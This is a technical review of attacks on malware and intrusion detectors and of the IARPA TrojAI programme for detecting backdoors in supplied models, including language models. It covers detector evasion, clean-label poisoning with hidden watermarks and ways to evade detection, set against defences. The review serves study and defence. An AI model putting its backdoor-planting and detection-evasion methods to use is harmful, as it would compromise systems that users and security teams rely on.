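*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), by contrast, reports that none of the attack programs tested on Windows files could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. EMBER, a 2018 classifier that was long the academic standard, was much easier to fool, and leading antivirus products held up better than the rest. The researchers did not check whether the altered files still worked. Skipping that check normally makes evasion easier, so the failed attacks are good evidence that the advanced classifiers are robust. The findings also suggest that results on EMBER are a poor guide to how current products perform. REPLICANT's success on Android may not carry over to Windows, where both the files and the detectors are different.

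Attacks on live traffic are harder still because the sender has to shape each packet before knowing what comes next. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites an attack that changed only outgoing packets, as they were sent, and still evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time. *NetGuise* (2026) examines the related problem of disguising traffic from a censor whose software classifies a connection by its opening packets. The classifiers remained vulnerable to cautious changes that real software could make, even when the sender could not see the model. Knowing the later packets in advance would have helped the sender considerably. *NetGuise* also warns that a censor who tightens the rules against disguised traffic may block more legitimate traffic, and the same trade-off applies to intrusion detectors.

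Language models might reduce the time and effort needed to alter malware without breaking it, but this is uncertain. *LLMalMorph* (2025) describes tests on ten malware programs of 230 to 8,031 lines, covering detection, preserved function and human effort. Effort matters because a variant that an expert has to repair by hand may save no work. Language models also need to be compared with older tools. In 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues needed less than two minutes for most apps without a language model, and McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning. High evasion rates alone therefore do not show that language models have reduced the time or effort needed.

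Language models can also serve as detectors. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared RoBERTa, a small language model that reads each network flow as text, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The two performed equally well on the network that supplied their training data. When the researchers altered features of the flows to imitate evasion, RoBERTa scored about 17 points higher on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. On a different network, XGBoost led by 15 points, and RoBERTa flagged 78% of harmless flows as attacks. The evasion tests changed only these features and not the traffic itself, so RoBERTa's advantage might shrink or grow with real traffic.

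Detectors do poorly on new networks partly because they learn the wrong features. In one dataset, different machines had generated the harmless and malicious traffic, and a counter in each packet identified the machine that sent it. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by recognising the machines. After Atif and Ali removed the counter, the detector's F1 on a second network was only about 5. Removing seven more suspect features raised it to 81. Its score on the original network stayed above 99 throughout, so ordinary testing on that network would not have revealed the fault.

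### Are cyber models harder to attack?

The table compares the two domains on five points that bear on Chadha's claim that cyber models are much harder to attack.

| | Media domain | Cyber domain |
|---|---|---|
| What may the attacker change? | Any pixel in a digital image, but only a patch or object in a real scene | Only what leaves the program or traffic working, often by adding material |
| Can the attacker work back from features? | Yes for digital images, since the gradient leads back to each pixel | Usually not, and side effects are hard to predict |
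| Who would notice? | People miss small pixel changes but can see a patch | Few people read raw files or traffic, but other software may check them |
| What access does the attacker have? | Often a similar public model, or a captured drone | Easy trials on a public malware scanner, few or none on a protected intrusion detector |
| How fast do the data age? | Vehicles change slowly, but a disguise can change in a day | New malware and attacks appear constantly |

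The claim holds for digital images. The image attack's fall from 98% to 0.5% after repair roughly indicates how much difference it makes when altered data must stay consistent.

For drones, it is fairer to compare malware evasion with a printed patch, which distance, angle and light can spoil. A malicious file reaches the detector exactly as the attacker wrote it, and the attacker can make large changes because the file does not have to look unchanged to a person. Evading a malware scanner may well be easier than hiding a vehicle from a drone at 120 metres, although no experiment has measured the two on a common scale.

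Chadha's claim fits intrusion detectors better than malware scanners, mainly because intruders cannot see the detector's output. The rapid ageing of the data can help the defender, because an attack tuned to last year's model may fail on this year's, but it also makes the model less accurate. Atif and Ali cite an experiment in which a language model's accuracy fell from 98% to 79% on attacks from a later period, even though no one had designed those attacks to evade it.

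### A vehicle that has to detect its own intruders

An unmanned vehicle may have to guard its own network. Such vehicles often operate without a radio link, either to stay hidden or because there is no coverage, so a security team cannot monitor them, as Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*. The researchers, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, trained software to respond to cyberattacks on the THeMIS, a tracked ground vehicle that Ukraine has received for evacuating casualties and clearing routes. In their scenario, a compromised supplier has planted a component that attacks from inside, for example by switching on the brakes. The software learned in a simple simulation and then ran on a real vehicle.

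Madsen and colleagues assume that something else detects the attack before their software responds. The software waits for that detection because an unnecessary response can damage the vehicle or its cargo, so it never responds to an attacker who evades the detector.

False alarms are dangerous too. At the 78% false alarm rate RoBERTa reached on an unfamiliar network, a vehicle that sees 10,000 harmless network flows in an hour would raise 7,800 false alarms. At a rate of 1%, it would still raise 100. In an office, an analyst can check these alarms. A vehicle without a communications link would have to ignore them or act on them, and Madsen and colleagues warn that shutting down one computer to stop a suspected leak could make the vehicle crash.

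Carrying the detector on board also makes it easier for an intruder to reach the model. Apruzzese and colleagues consider lack of such access the most realistic protection. Madsen and colleagues note that a Moscow think tank has offered a reward for a captured THeMIS. An enemy who got one with a working detector could test attacks on the detector as freely as the researchers tested pages in Chrome.

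The vehicle's own traffic may partly make up for this. Its sensors and motors exchange a limited set of messages, which are probably more regular than a university's traffic, so 12 unexplained connections would be easier to spot. An extra 1.3 megabytes would also stand out on a slow radio link. The evasion experiments described here used phone apps, Windows files and conventional network data, so they did not measure how much this regularity helps.

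## Poisoned training data in malware and intrusion detection

To evade a detector without poisoning it, an attacker has to alter each malicious file or connection until the model classifies it as harmless. Poisoning takes more work at the start but can save work later. If the attacker trains the model to classify files with a hidden mark as harmless, the same mark can get many different malicious files past it. Malware and intrusion detectors are vulnerable to poisoning because their owners retrain them often, partly on data that strangers supply.

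### How an outsider's files reach the model

Detectors become less accurate as software and attacks change, a problem known as concept drift. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy et al., 2024) gives the example of a new application on a network. Its harmless traffic differs from the training data, so the detector may flag it until the owner retrains the model on recent traffic. An attacker's samples also look unfamiliar, so tools that select unfamiliar data for retraining can select them too.

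*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a more direct route into malware detectors. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and struggle to cover the huge variety of harmless software, so they often rely on online platforms where anyone can submit programs. The platform runs several antivirus products on each file and derives the label from their results, so attackers can submit files of their choice but can't set the labels.

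Clean-label poisoning works within this limit. The attacker adds the same watermark, a chosen combination of feature values, to many harmless programs and submits them. The antivirus products correctly label the programs as harmless, and a model trained on them learns to associate the watermark with harmless programs. The watermark then acts as a backdoor trigger, so malware that carries it can pass as harmless.

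A few thousand files can be enough because hardly any others share the watermark. Suppose ten of the original training files happen to have the same combination of values, and five of them are malicious. The combination then doesn't help the model distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. After the attacker adds 6,000 watermarked harmless files, 6,005 of the 6,010 files with the combination, or 99.9%, are harmless. Checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack because every label is correct.

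### What 6,000 poisoned files did

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset with 2,351 features for each of 1.1 million Windows programs. The EMBER classifier in the previous section came with this dataset. The training set contains 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious, and the test set contains 200,000. A program counts as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products have flagged it.

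The team attacked LightGBM, a model that combines 100 decision trees, and EmberNN, a neural network with four layers. Before the attack, LightGBM missed 1.7% of the malware in the test set and EmberNN missed 1.1%. To choose the watermark, the team looked for influential features using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the features.

The table shows the percentage of watermarked malware that the poisoned models still detected. The test used only malware that the clean model had detected without a watermark, so the baseline is 100%.

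| Model | Features in the watermark | Poisoned share of the training set | Watermarked malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 8, chosen from all features | 0.25% (1,500 files) | 30.9% |
| LightGBM | 8, chosen from all features | 0.5% (3,000 files) | 10.1% |
| LightGBM | 8, chosen from all features | 1% (6,000 files) | 2.8% |
| EmberNN | 32, chosen from all features | 1% (6,000 files) | 5.1% |
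| LightGBM | 17 that software can edit | 1% (6,000 files) | 55.8% |
| EmberNN | 17 that software can edit | 1% (6,000 files) | 41.0% |

LightGBM's accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 98.6%, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

To poison 1% of a company's 100 million training files, an attacker would have to upload a million files, which might attract attention. But if the company updates an existing model with a batch of 100,000 recent files, the attacker would need only 1,000 to make up 1%.

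The last two rows are closer to a real attack, because the watermark uses only the 17 features that the team's software could set in almost any Windows program. With this restriction, LightGBM caught 56% of the watermarked malware in these runs instead of 3%, though Severi and colleagues describe the attack's loss of effectiveness as slight. Doubling the poisoned share to 2% removed most of the difference.

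Editing real programs also caused failures. The software could not add the LightGBM watermark to 25 of 100 harmless programs, mostly because they were already too large. The other 75 still behaved harmlessly, and two antivirus products did not change their verdicts. Of the malware that the software did watermark, only 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously. An attacker can discard the programs that fail, so the failures make the attack more work but do not prevent it.

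Poisoning may not explain all of the missed malware. Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, found that malware with this kind of watermark often evades a clean model too. In their tests, poisoned models caught 3.42% of it, and clean models could catch only 3.57%. In those cases the watermark alone was enough to evade detection, and the poisoned files added almost nothing. A study of poisoning should therefore also test the watermark on a clean model.

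### Removing the poison before training

Data sanitisation means finding and removing suspect samples before training. Severi and colleagues tried three methods, each on the 32 most important features. The most successful was an isolation forest, which flags samples that are easy to separate from the rest. When the watermark used rare values, the isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files from LightGBM's training set, along with 11,184 clean ones, about 4% of the harmless files. The retrained model caught 99% of the watermarked malware. A clustering method did much worse, discarding about a third of the harmless files and still missing more than a third of the poisoned files.

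The isolation forest removed only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files when the watermark was made of values that often occur together in harmless programs. However, this watermark was much weaker, and LightGBM caught 83% of the malware carrying it even without a defence. Attackers limited to the 17 editable features therefore had to choose between a strong watermark and a well-hidden one.

Chadha, whose poster describes attacks on cyber models as "much harder", worked on a different defence. She co-wrote *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models* (Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues, 2021), which deals with network intrusion detectors. The paper's attack inserted mislabelled samples close to selected genuine ones and cut the detector's accuracy from 95% to less than 50%. It was meant to degrade the whole model, so it used neither correct labels nor a backdoor.

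The defence trains an ensemble of models, each on a different part of the data, and compares their predictions for every sample. A model that trained on a mislabelled sample may repeat the wrong label, while a model that saw only the genuine samples around it will probably give the right one. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign. If a share *p* of the models votes "malicious", a simple measure of disagreement is

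*p* × (1 − *p*)

With ten models, this is 0 when they all agree, 0.09 when they split nine to one and 0.25 when they split evenly.

Nested training uses this ranking to build up the training set in stages. The defender adds a batch of samples, trains a new model, checks its performance and repeats this with the next batch. If the most trusted samples go in first, a sudden drop in performance suggests that the latest batch contains poisoned samples. An ensemble of ten support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, withstood poisoning of up to 30% of the training data. In *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (2022), Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, much the same team, used disagreement to decide which samples to remove.

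Clean-label poisoning is harder to catch this way because the backdoor does not lower accuracy on ordinary files. The models may also agree with each other. A random tenth of the poisoned EMBER training set would still contain about 600 watermarked files, which may be enough for every model to learn the watermark.

Chadha's poster therefore adds noise to the samples, with the most noise on the most important features:

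noisy value of feature *j* = original value + *c* × *I*ⱼ × random number

Here *I*ⱼ is the feature's importance and *c* sets the overall amount of noise. According to the poster, a clean-label attack makes the model rely too heavily on the features most closely associated with harmless software. Noise on those features should therefore increase a poisoned model's loss more than a clean model's.

A model that adds up contributions from its features shows why. Suppose a positive total means "malicious", the watermark contributes −6 and the rest of a malicious file contributes +4. The total is −2, so the file passes. If noise halves the watermark's contribution to −3, the total rises to +1 and the model flags the file. Noise is less likely to change the classification of an ordinary file whose evidence is spread over hundreds of features. Yudin and colleagues at Peraton Labs apply the same idea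 to files and traffic that reach a model already in use. They warn that too little noise leaves the backdoor working, while too much also changes the model's outputs for legitimate data.

### Which results belong to which data

The poster describes EMBER and the clean-label attack by Severi and colleagues. However, it cites Venkatesan and colleagues for its results with 1% poisoned samples over ten runs, and their paper is about network data and mislabelled samples. The citation may refer only to nested training, which that paper introduced. A paper by Ho and colleagues, including Chadha, matches the poster's case study much better. They combined nested training with feature noise on EMBER, and the share of watermarked malware that the models caught rose from 3.42% to 93.2%.

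The 30% figure applies to network intrusion data and the 93.2% figure to Windows files, so together they are not evidence that nested training protects a malware detector when 30% of its files carry a watermark.

An attacker who knew about the noise could put the watermark in less important features, which receive less noise, or use values that real harmless programs share. One who knew about the ranking could look for samples on which the ensemble agrees. Each change would probably make the backdoor weaker or harder to create, but the defender cannot assume that the attack would fail.

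### Watermarks in network traffic

Clean-label attacks also work on network data. Severi, Boboila and colleagues, including researchers from Peraton Labs and the US Army Research Laboratory, studied these attacks in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. They call nested training "high-cost" and propose a less demanding method for relatively small models.

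Their software groups the harmless training samples into clusters, using only the four most important of about 1,100 features. It treats the largest cluster as clean and trains a model on that cluster and the malicious samples. It then adds the clusters on which this model has the lowest loss to the clean set, and repeats the process until the set contains 80% of the clusters. Watermarked samples tend to form tight clusters of their own and end up in the remaining 20%, which the software discards or overwrites with values from the clean data.

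The team tested the method on recorded botnet traffic. At 1% poisoning, 88% of the malicious samples evaded a decision-tree detector. After the software discarded the suspect clusters, only 0.15% evaded it, and its F1 was 95. The method was far less useful for a neural network, whose F1 averaged only 46 to 65, depending on the amount of poison. When the attack used a stealthier watermark that imitated normal traffic, 31% to 65% of the poisoned samples remained in the decision-tree detector's training data, but the attack was also less effective.

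Defences from image research did badly on the same traffic. One of them, spectral signatures, uses the values that a neural network computes internally to find poisoned samples. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it removed 1,000 samples, of which an average of 4.8 were poisoned, about as many as random removal would have caught.

The team discusses several ways to evade its defence but does not test them. An attacker could avoid the most important features, spread different watermarks over many clusters, or try to place the poison in the largest cluster. The team argues that the first two would weaken the backdoor and that the third is difficult because the attacker must estimate where the training data are densest.

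### Stronger and quieter attacks in 2026

Recent work has weakened the trade-off between strength and concealment. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) kept the watermark's features fixed and compared ways of choosing their values. It also compared poisoning random harmless files with poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. The table shows results for the 2018 version of EMBER with 1% poisoning. Attack success is the share of watermarked malware that a clean model detects and the poisoned one misses, so it excludes malware that evades detection without poisoning.

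| Values in the watermark | Success, random files | Poison found by isolation forest | Success, malware-like files | Poison found by isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 77.7% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Values near the top of each feature's range | 45.6% | 26.3% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 46.9% | 0.1% | 86.9% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for defenders because the isolation forest detected none of the poisoned files, yet the attack still succeeded 87% of the time when those files resembled malware. In the 2020 experiments, a similar watermark was also hard to find but let only about 17% of the malware through.

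On Windows files from the 2024 version of EMBER, rare values succeeded only 16% of the time with random files but 99% with malware-like ones. The choice of files mattered more than the age of the data. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature values, not the programs themselves, so these figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with working files.

In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited real programs. They note that clean-label poisoning is normally difficult because harmless programs already look harmless, so the model can classify them correctly without learning the watermark. They therefore made harmless programs look more suspicious to the current detector before adding the watermark, so that the watermark became the best explanation for the "harmless" label. The attack needed only the detector's scores and outperformed earlier methods, especially when few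 samples were poisoned. Outside antivirus products still labelled the altered programs harmless, and typical defences gave only limited protection.

A defender who misses poisoned data may still be able to repair the model after training. *PBP* describes a method for repairing malware classifiers that needs only a small part of the training data.

### Is poisoning harder than with images?

Poisoned data are harder to create in the cyber domain than in imagery. An attacker can paint a patch on any digital photograph, but the malware researchers could reliably edit only 17 of 2,351 features, and those edits often broke the malware. Izmailov and colleagues also describe poisoning attacks on cyber systems as especially challenging because the altered data must be realisable.

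Poisoned data is often easier to get into a malware detector's training set than into a drone's, because malware platforms accept uploads. An enemy without access to the drone's image archive has to put the right objects in front of the camera and hope that the footage is used for training.

Defenders also have a harder job with cyber data than with images, because checking a program or a traffic log takes an expert, while almost anyone can check whether a photograph shows a lorry. Harmless software is also so varied that an unusual file is weak evidence of an attack, and a filter that removes outliers may throw out the specialised programs that an armed force uses. Clean-label poisons, which carry correct labels, are a problem in both domains, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) ranks them among the most troublesome threats to image models.

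Chadha's "much harder" therefore fairly describes making the poison, but not the whole attack. The difference also depends on where the training data come from. A detector trained only on a closed military network's own traffic is difficult for an outsider to poison, because the attacker must first make a machine on that network send the watermarked traffic. A commercial malware scanner on the same network lacks this protection if its supplier trains it on public uploads.

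## Hidden backdoors in supplied models: the TrojAI programme

Filters that remove poisoned samples need the training data, which buyers often don't get. A defence ministry that orders a model for recognising vehicles may receive only the finished network, a file of millions of weights. The ministry's own test images will reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model for telling soldiers from civilians that an attacker has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

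IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether engineers could use software to detect such backdoors before deployment by inspecting the model alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), presents the results. The teams that built the detectors helped write it, so parts of it are developers' accounts of their own methods.

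An honest supplier can also deliver a model with a backdoor. An attacker can download a public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name for developers to build on. Some large image collections are spread over many servers, so an attacker who buys an expired web address can replace part of a collection. An employee who can edit the training code can add a backdoor directly. Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in use outside laboratories, although attackers have put ordinary malicious code into model files. TrojAI detectors also found no coordinated attack among models in public repositories, but this is only mildly reassuring because the detectors miss some backdoors in tests.

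### Thousands of models with known answers

The programme's test teams, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round NIST published a labelled training set of models and kept a separate test set secret. The competing teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on its own computers without an internet connection, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST held back a third set of models to check for this. In the image round NIST examined most closely, scores on the two secret sets were similar.

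The rounds began with traffic-sign classifiers in June 2020 and moved on to text, object detection, simulated robots, malware and finally large language models. The number of published models fell from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round, partly because NIST wanted to reflect that a real buyer has few examples to compare.

The main score eventually became the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector).

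In the early image rounds, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Some polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture. To make a model learn the exact rule, the testers also put polygons on other signs and left the labels of those signs correct.

One backdoor more closely resembles a threat to unmanned vehicles. A simulated wheeled robot learned to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around the robot. When those objects moved in a certain formation, such as flanking the robot, it drove at the obstacle instead. An enemy could activate such a backdoor without tampering with the robot's sensors or software.

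### Traces in the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for signs of a backdoor, usually without running the model. In a common version, software summarises the weights in each layer with figures such as the average, the spread and the largest value. A classifier is trained on these figures from many models known to be clean or backdoored, and then scores a new model. One such detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in the PDF malware round.

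A simpler test, from the University of California, San Diego, uses only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger can push any image into one class, that class has to accept an unusually wide range of features, so its weights tend to have a larger total. Suppose a model has five classes with totals of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

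*Q* = (4.0 − 1.2) / (4.0 − 0.9) ≈ 0.90

The usual threshold for five values at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the last class is suspicious. A trigger that affects only one type of sign would probably leave a weaker trace.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method that detects backdoors by feeding a model's weights directly to a simple classifier, without any knowledge of the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, it reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers in September 2022, but no more than 0.56 on object detectors in February 2023, barely better than guessing.

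Comparing models is difficult partly because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two models can behave identically but have the same weights in different positions, so comparing them position by position is meaningless. The problem is small if both models started from the same public model, because their weights stay roughly aligned. If each started from random weights, the software can sort the weights by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign models trained from random weights. On a set of image models that mostly started from public ones, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design. A buyer therefore needs to know how the supplier trained a model before deciding whether to sort its weights.

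Weight analysis also becomes less reliable as models grow, because a backdoor can spread across a large model's many spare weights. In one comparison that held the data and trigger type constant, detection got worse as model size increased. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also give the classifier more features to learn from, so it needs more examples. That need is probably the biggest obstacle for a military buyer, who is unlikely to have dozens of clean and backdoored versions of a specialised drone model.

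### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The software takes clean images *x*, chooses a possible target class *t*, and looks for a pattern *P* and an area *M* to put it in. In outline, it solves

minimise over *P* and *M* the average of *L*( *f*(*x* with *P* inside *M*), *t* ) + *λ* × size of *M*

The first part is small when the pattern makes the model answer *t*. The second part penalises large patterns, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The software starts with an arbitrary pattern, follows the gradient to improve it, and repeats the search for other classes. In a clean model, making the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign might take a pattern that covers 10% of the picture. If 0.5% is enough for one target class, the model may have a backdoor.

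The search uses the same type of calculation as designing an adversarial patch, and it can be slow. If a trigger works on only one type of sign, the software may have to try every pair of source and target classes. A classifier with 120 classes has 120 × 119 = 14,280 pairs, which would take about ten days at a minute each. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University and its partners, cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by repeatedly picking the most promising class instead of finishing each one in turn. For object detectors, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, against a limit of ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search to promising parts of the image.

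Text needs another adaptation because software cannot change a word slightly and measure the effect. Instead, the software can give the model a weighted mixture of all the words that the model knows, then adjust the weights and gradually force the mixture towards a single word.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in eight rounds.

| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
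|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Traffic signs | not reported | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Traffic signs | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | not reported |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Command-and-control traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | not reported | 1.00 |

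Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models, but their figures are more mixed. Inversion was clearly better than weight analysis in February 2023 but worse in September 2022. Their trigger inversion results also include at least one detector, for simulated robots, that does not reconstruct a trigger.

Inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It can fail if the trigger changes the whole picture, if several triggers lead to the same class, or if the trigger looks like something that belongs in the scene. An attacker can also train the model so that the gradient no longer leads the search towards the trigger. A team at Indiana University built such an attack, called GRASP, and reports that it evaded gradient-based detection while the backdoor still worked.

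However, when inversion succeeds, it gives the buyer a pattern to test, while weight analysis gives only a suspicion score. A ministry could print the pattern, put it on a vehicle and see whether the drone's model fails.

### Images compared with PDFs and network traffic

The testers could put a polygon almost anywhere in a picture and change the label, but they had less freedom in the cyber rounds. The PDF models classified each document from 135 numbers, such as its page count. To build a trigger, the testers set 3 to 30 of the most influential numbers to common or rare values. They kept a poisoned sample only if a software tool confirmed that a real PDF could have those values. For Android apps, they changed only the permissions and hardware listed in the manifest file. These were clean-label attacks, like those on malware detectors in the previous section.

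The third cyber round used models that detect command-and-control traffic, the messages between infected computers and the person who controls them. Each model read the first 784 bytes of an exchange as a 28-by-28-pixel image. The trigger could change only the contents of the packets, because altering the headers might have made the packets invalid.

These limits made triggers harder to build but had no consistent effect on how hard they were to detect. The best detectors scored 0.99 on PDF and Android models but only about 0.7 on traffic models, even though the traffic models used picture-like data and ResNet, a standard design for image recognition.

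Model size may explain part of the difference. The stored files average about 0.17 megabytes for a PDF model and 61 megabytes for a traffic model. But the traffic round also had only 48 published models to learn from, compared with 120 for PDFs, so it is unclear from these results how much each factor contributed.

Scores also depended on the detection method. On the PDF models, a detector from the research institute SRI scored 0.67 using summaries of the weights, and another SRI version scored 0.80 using the raw weights. Detectors from other teams reached 0.99. A high score in the table therefore does not mean that any competent method would have found the backdoors.

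Reese and colleagues conclude that a method that works on one type of data often fails on another, and that the teams had to do significant work to move between types. The reasons are partly practical. A classifier trained on the weights of image models may not accept those of a text model, because the models have different numbers of layers and weights of different shapes. Words and many malware features, unlike pixels, can change only in steps. The likely form of the trigger also differs, so a search that favours small, compact patches is poorly suited to PDFs.

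NIST could not measure this directly because the detectors would not run on other types of data. It could compare them only across three rounds of image classification, and even there they often did poorly on models from other rounds. One team's August 2020 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from December 2020 and February 2021, with slightly better results on the December models. The same team's February 2021 detectors also worked on the August models and did fairly well on the December ones, but SRI's detectors from February 2021 did not do well on either.

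One of SRI's later detectors transferred much better to a new environment. It analysed how a simulated robot's decisions changed with its observations, which revealed that a backdoored robot did not treat deadly "lava" squares as something to avoid. The detector scored 0.99 in the first environment and 0.98 in a second one without adjustment. It relied on the behaviour the backdoor caused, which may change less between environments than the statistics of the weights. Both environments were grids with lava, though, so this is a modest test.

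### Backdoors nobody planted

A detector can also find a trigger in a model that no one has attacked. Models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. A patch of grass might then make a model report a cow, much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and say they make the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. The watermarks that evaded clean malware detectors in Ho and colleagues' tests are a similar case.

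Natural backdoors caused many false alarms in TrojAI, particularly in an early image round whose models had no adversarial training. Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural backdoors from injected ones. It first uses clean images to find the internal features that distinguish two classes, then checks whether the reconstructed trigger works through the same features. For example, if the nose is the only real difference between two people's faces, a trigger that turns one face into the other by replacing the nose is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

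The separation is less clear for object detectors. Patches found in clean models could succeed more than half the time, while the software's reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. The buyer therefore cannot tell the two apart by success rate alone, and ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence.

Whether a backdoor is natural or planted may not matter much to an operator, since an enemy who discovers a natural one can use it too. It matters more to the buyer's dealings with the supplier, because a natural backdoor calls for better model training, while a planted one calls for an investigation.

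### The limits of removal

A buyer who suspects a backdoor could try to remove it and keep the model. TrojAI added this task in its second phase and scored it with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before)

If the trigger works 80% of the time before treatment and 20% afterwards, the first factor is 0.75. If accuracy on clean images falls from 90% to 81%, the second factor is 0.9. Fidelity is the product of the two, about 0.68.

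Some methods remove units that seem to serve the backdoor, some retrain the model on clean data, and others leave the model alone and filter its inputs. On traffic-sign models, a simple method that removed weights scored 0.52. It also left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so a buyer who used it as a precaution would have ruined good models. An SRI method that corrects the network's internal signals while it runs did far better. Attack success fell to 7%, and accuracy stayed at 96% or more. (Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.)

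The SRI method was tested under favourable conditions. It needed 300 reference images and had learned from 288 similar traffic-sign models, half of which had known backdoors. In a separate test, using reference images from outside the task raised attack success from 18% to 29%.

Results on language models were much worse. The best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52, and the trigger still worked about 66% of the time. The example program that NIST gives teams as a template scored 0.45. The formula inflates these scores by treating the attack as fully removed in every clean model, so doing nothing would score 0.4 on a test set with 40% clean models. The entry that reduced attack success the most, to about 41%, also reduced the models' score on a general-knowledge test to 25%, the same as guessing, compared with 59% for the template.

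Even a good score does not prove that the backdoor is gone. The testers know the trigger and can measure whether it still works, but a buyer can test only the triggers it has found. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Perfect scores and a "security crisis"

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say they make traditional detection methods obsolete, but two teams got perfect scores in the first language-model round. That round had only 12 secret test models, and its backdoors were unusually easy to find because each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response. A model trained on the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it after seeing only the first word, which revealed the trigger.

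One of the winning methods, Purdue's BAIT, searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. It tries different opening words and checks whether the model continues them with unusually high probability. BAIT averaged 0.98 in a larger test on 125 models, so its success was not only luck. But it depends on the backdoor having a fixed response. In a later round, the testers trained models to answer correctly and then add an advertisement related to the question, so the wording changed every time. BAIT would probably have more trouble with this kind of backdoor.

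Searching for the trigger is no easier. BERT, a small language model from 2018, has a dictionary of 30,522 words and word parts, so a trigger made of three of them could be any of about 28 trillion sequences. Attackers can also use a subject as the trigger, such as any question about computer science, which leaves no specific phrase to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues also cite the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

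"Crisis" is a strong word for an attack when the same report records no cases outside laboratories. The narrower claim that TrojAI's detectors would not be enough to clear a modern language model for critical use is well supported.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but a buyer would expect far fewer. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 supplied models are backdoored, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It flags 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, 108 in all. The share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

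9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

With 500 backdoored models, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 50 clean ones, so 90% of its alarms would be right. The detector is equally good in both cases, and only the proportion of backdoored models has changed.

A buyer who rejected every flagged model would discard 11 good models for each backdoored one. That could be worthwhile for a model that helps choose targets, but not for one that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes. For most purposes, an alarm is a reason to investigate further, for example with a second detector. If that detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both would flag about 18 models, 8 of them backdoored. But both detectors may flag the same natural backdoors, which would make the improvement smaller.

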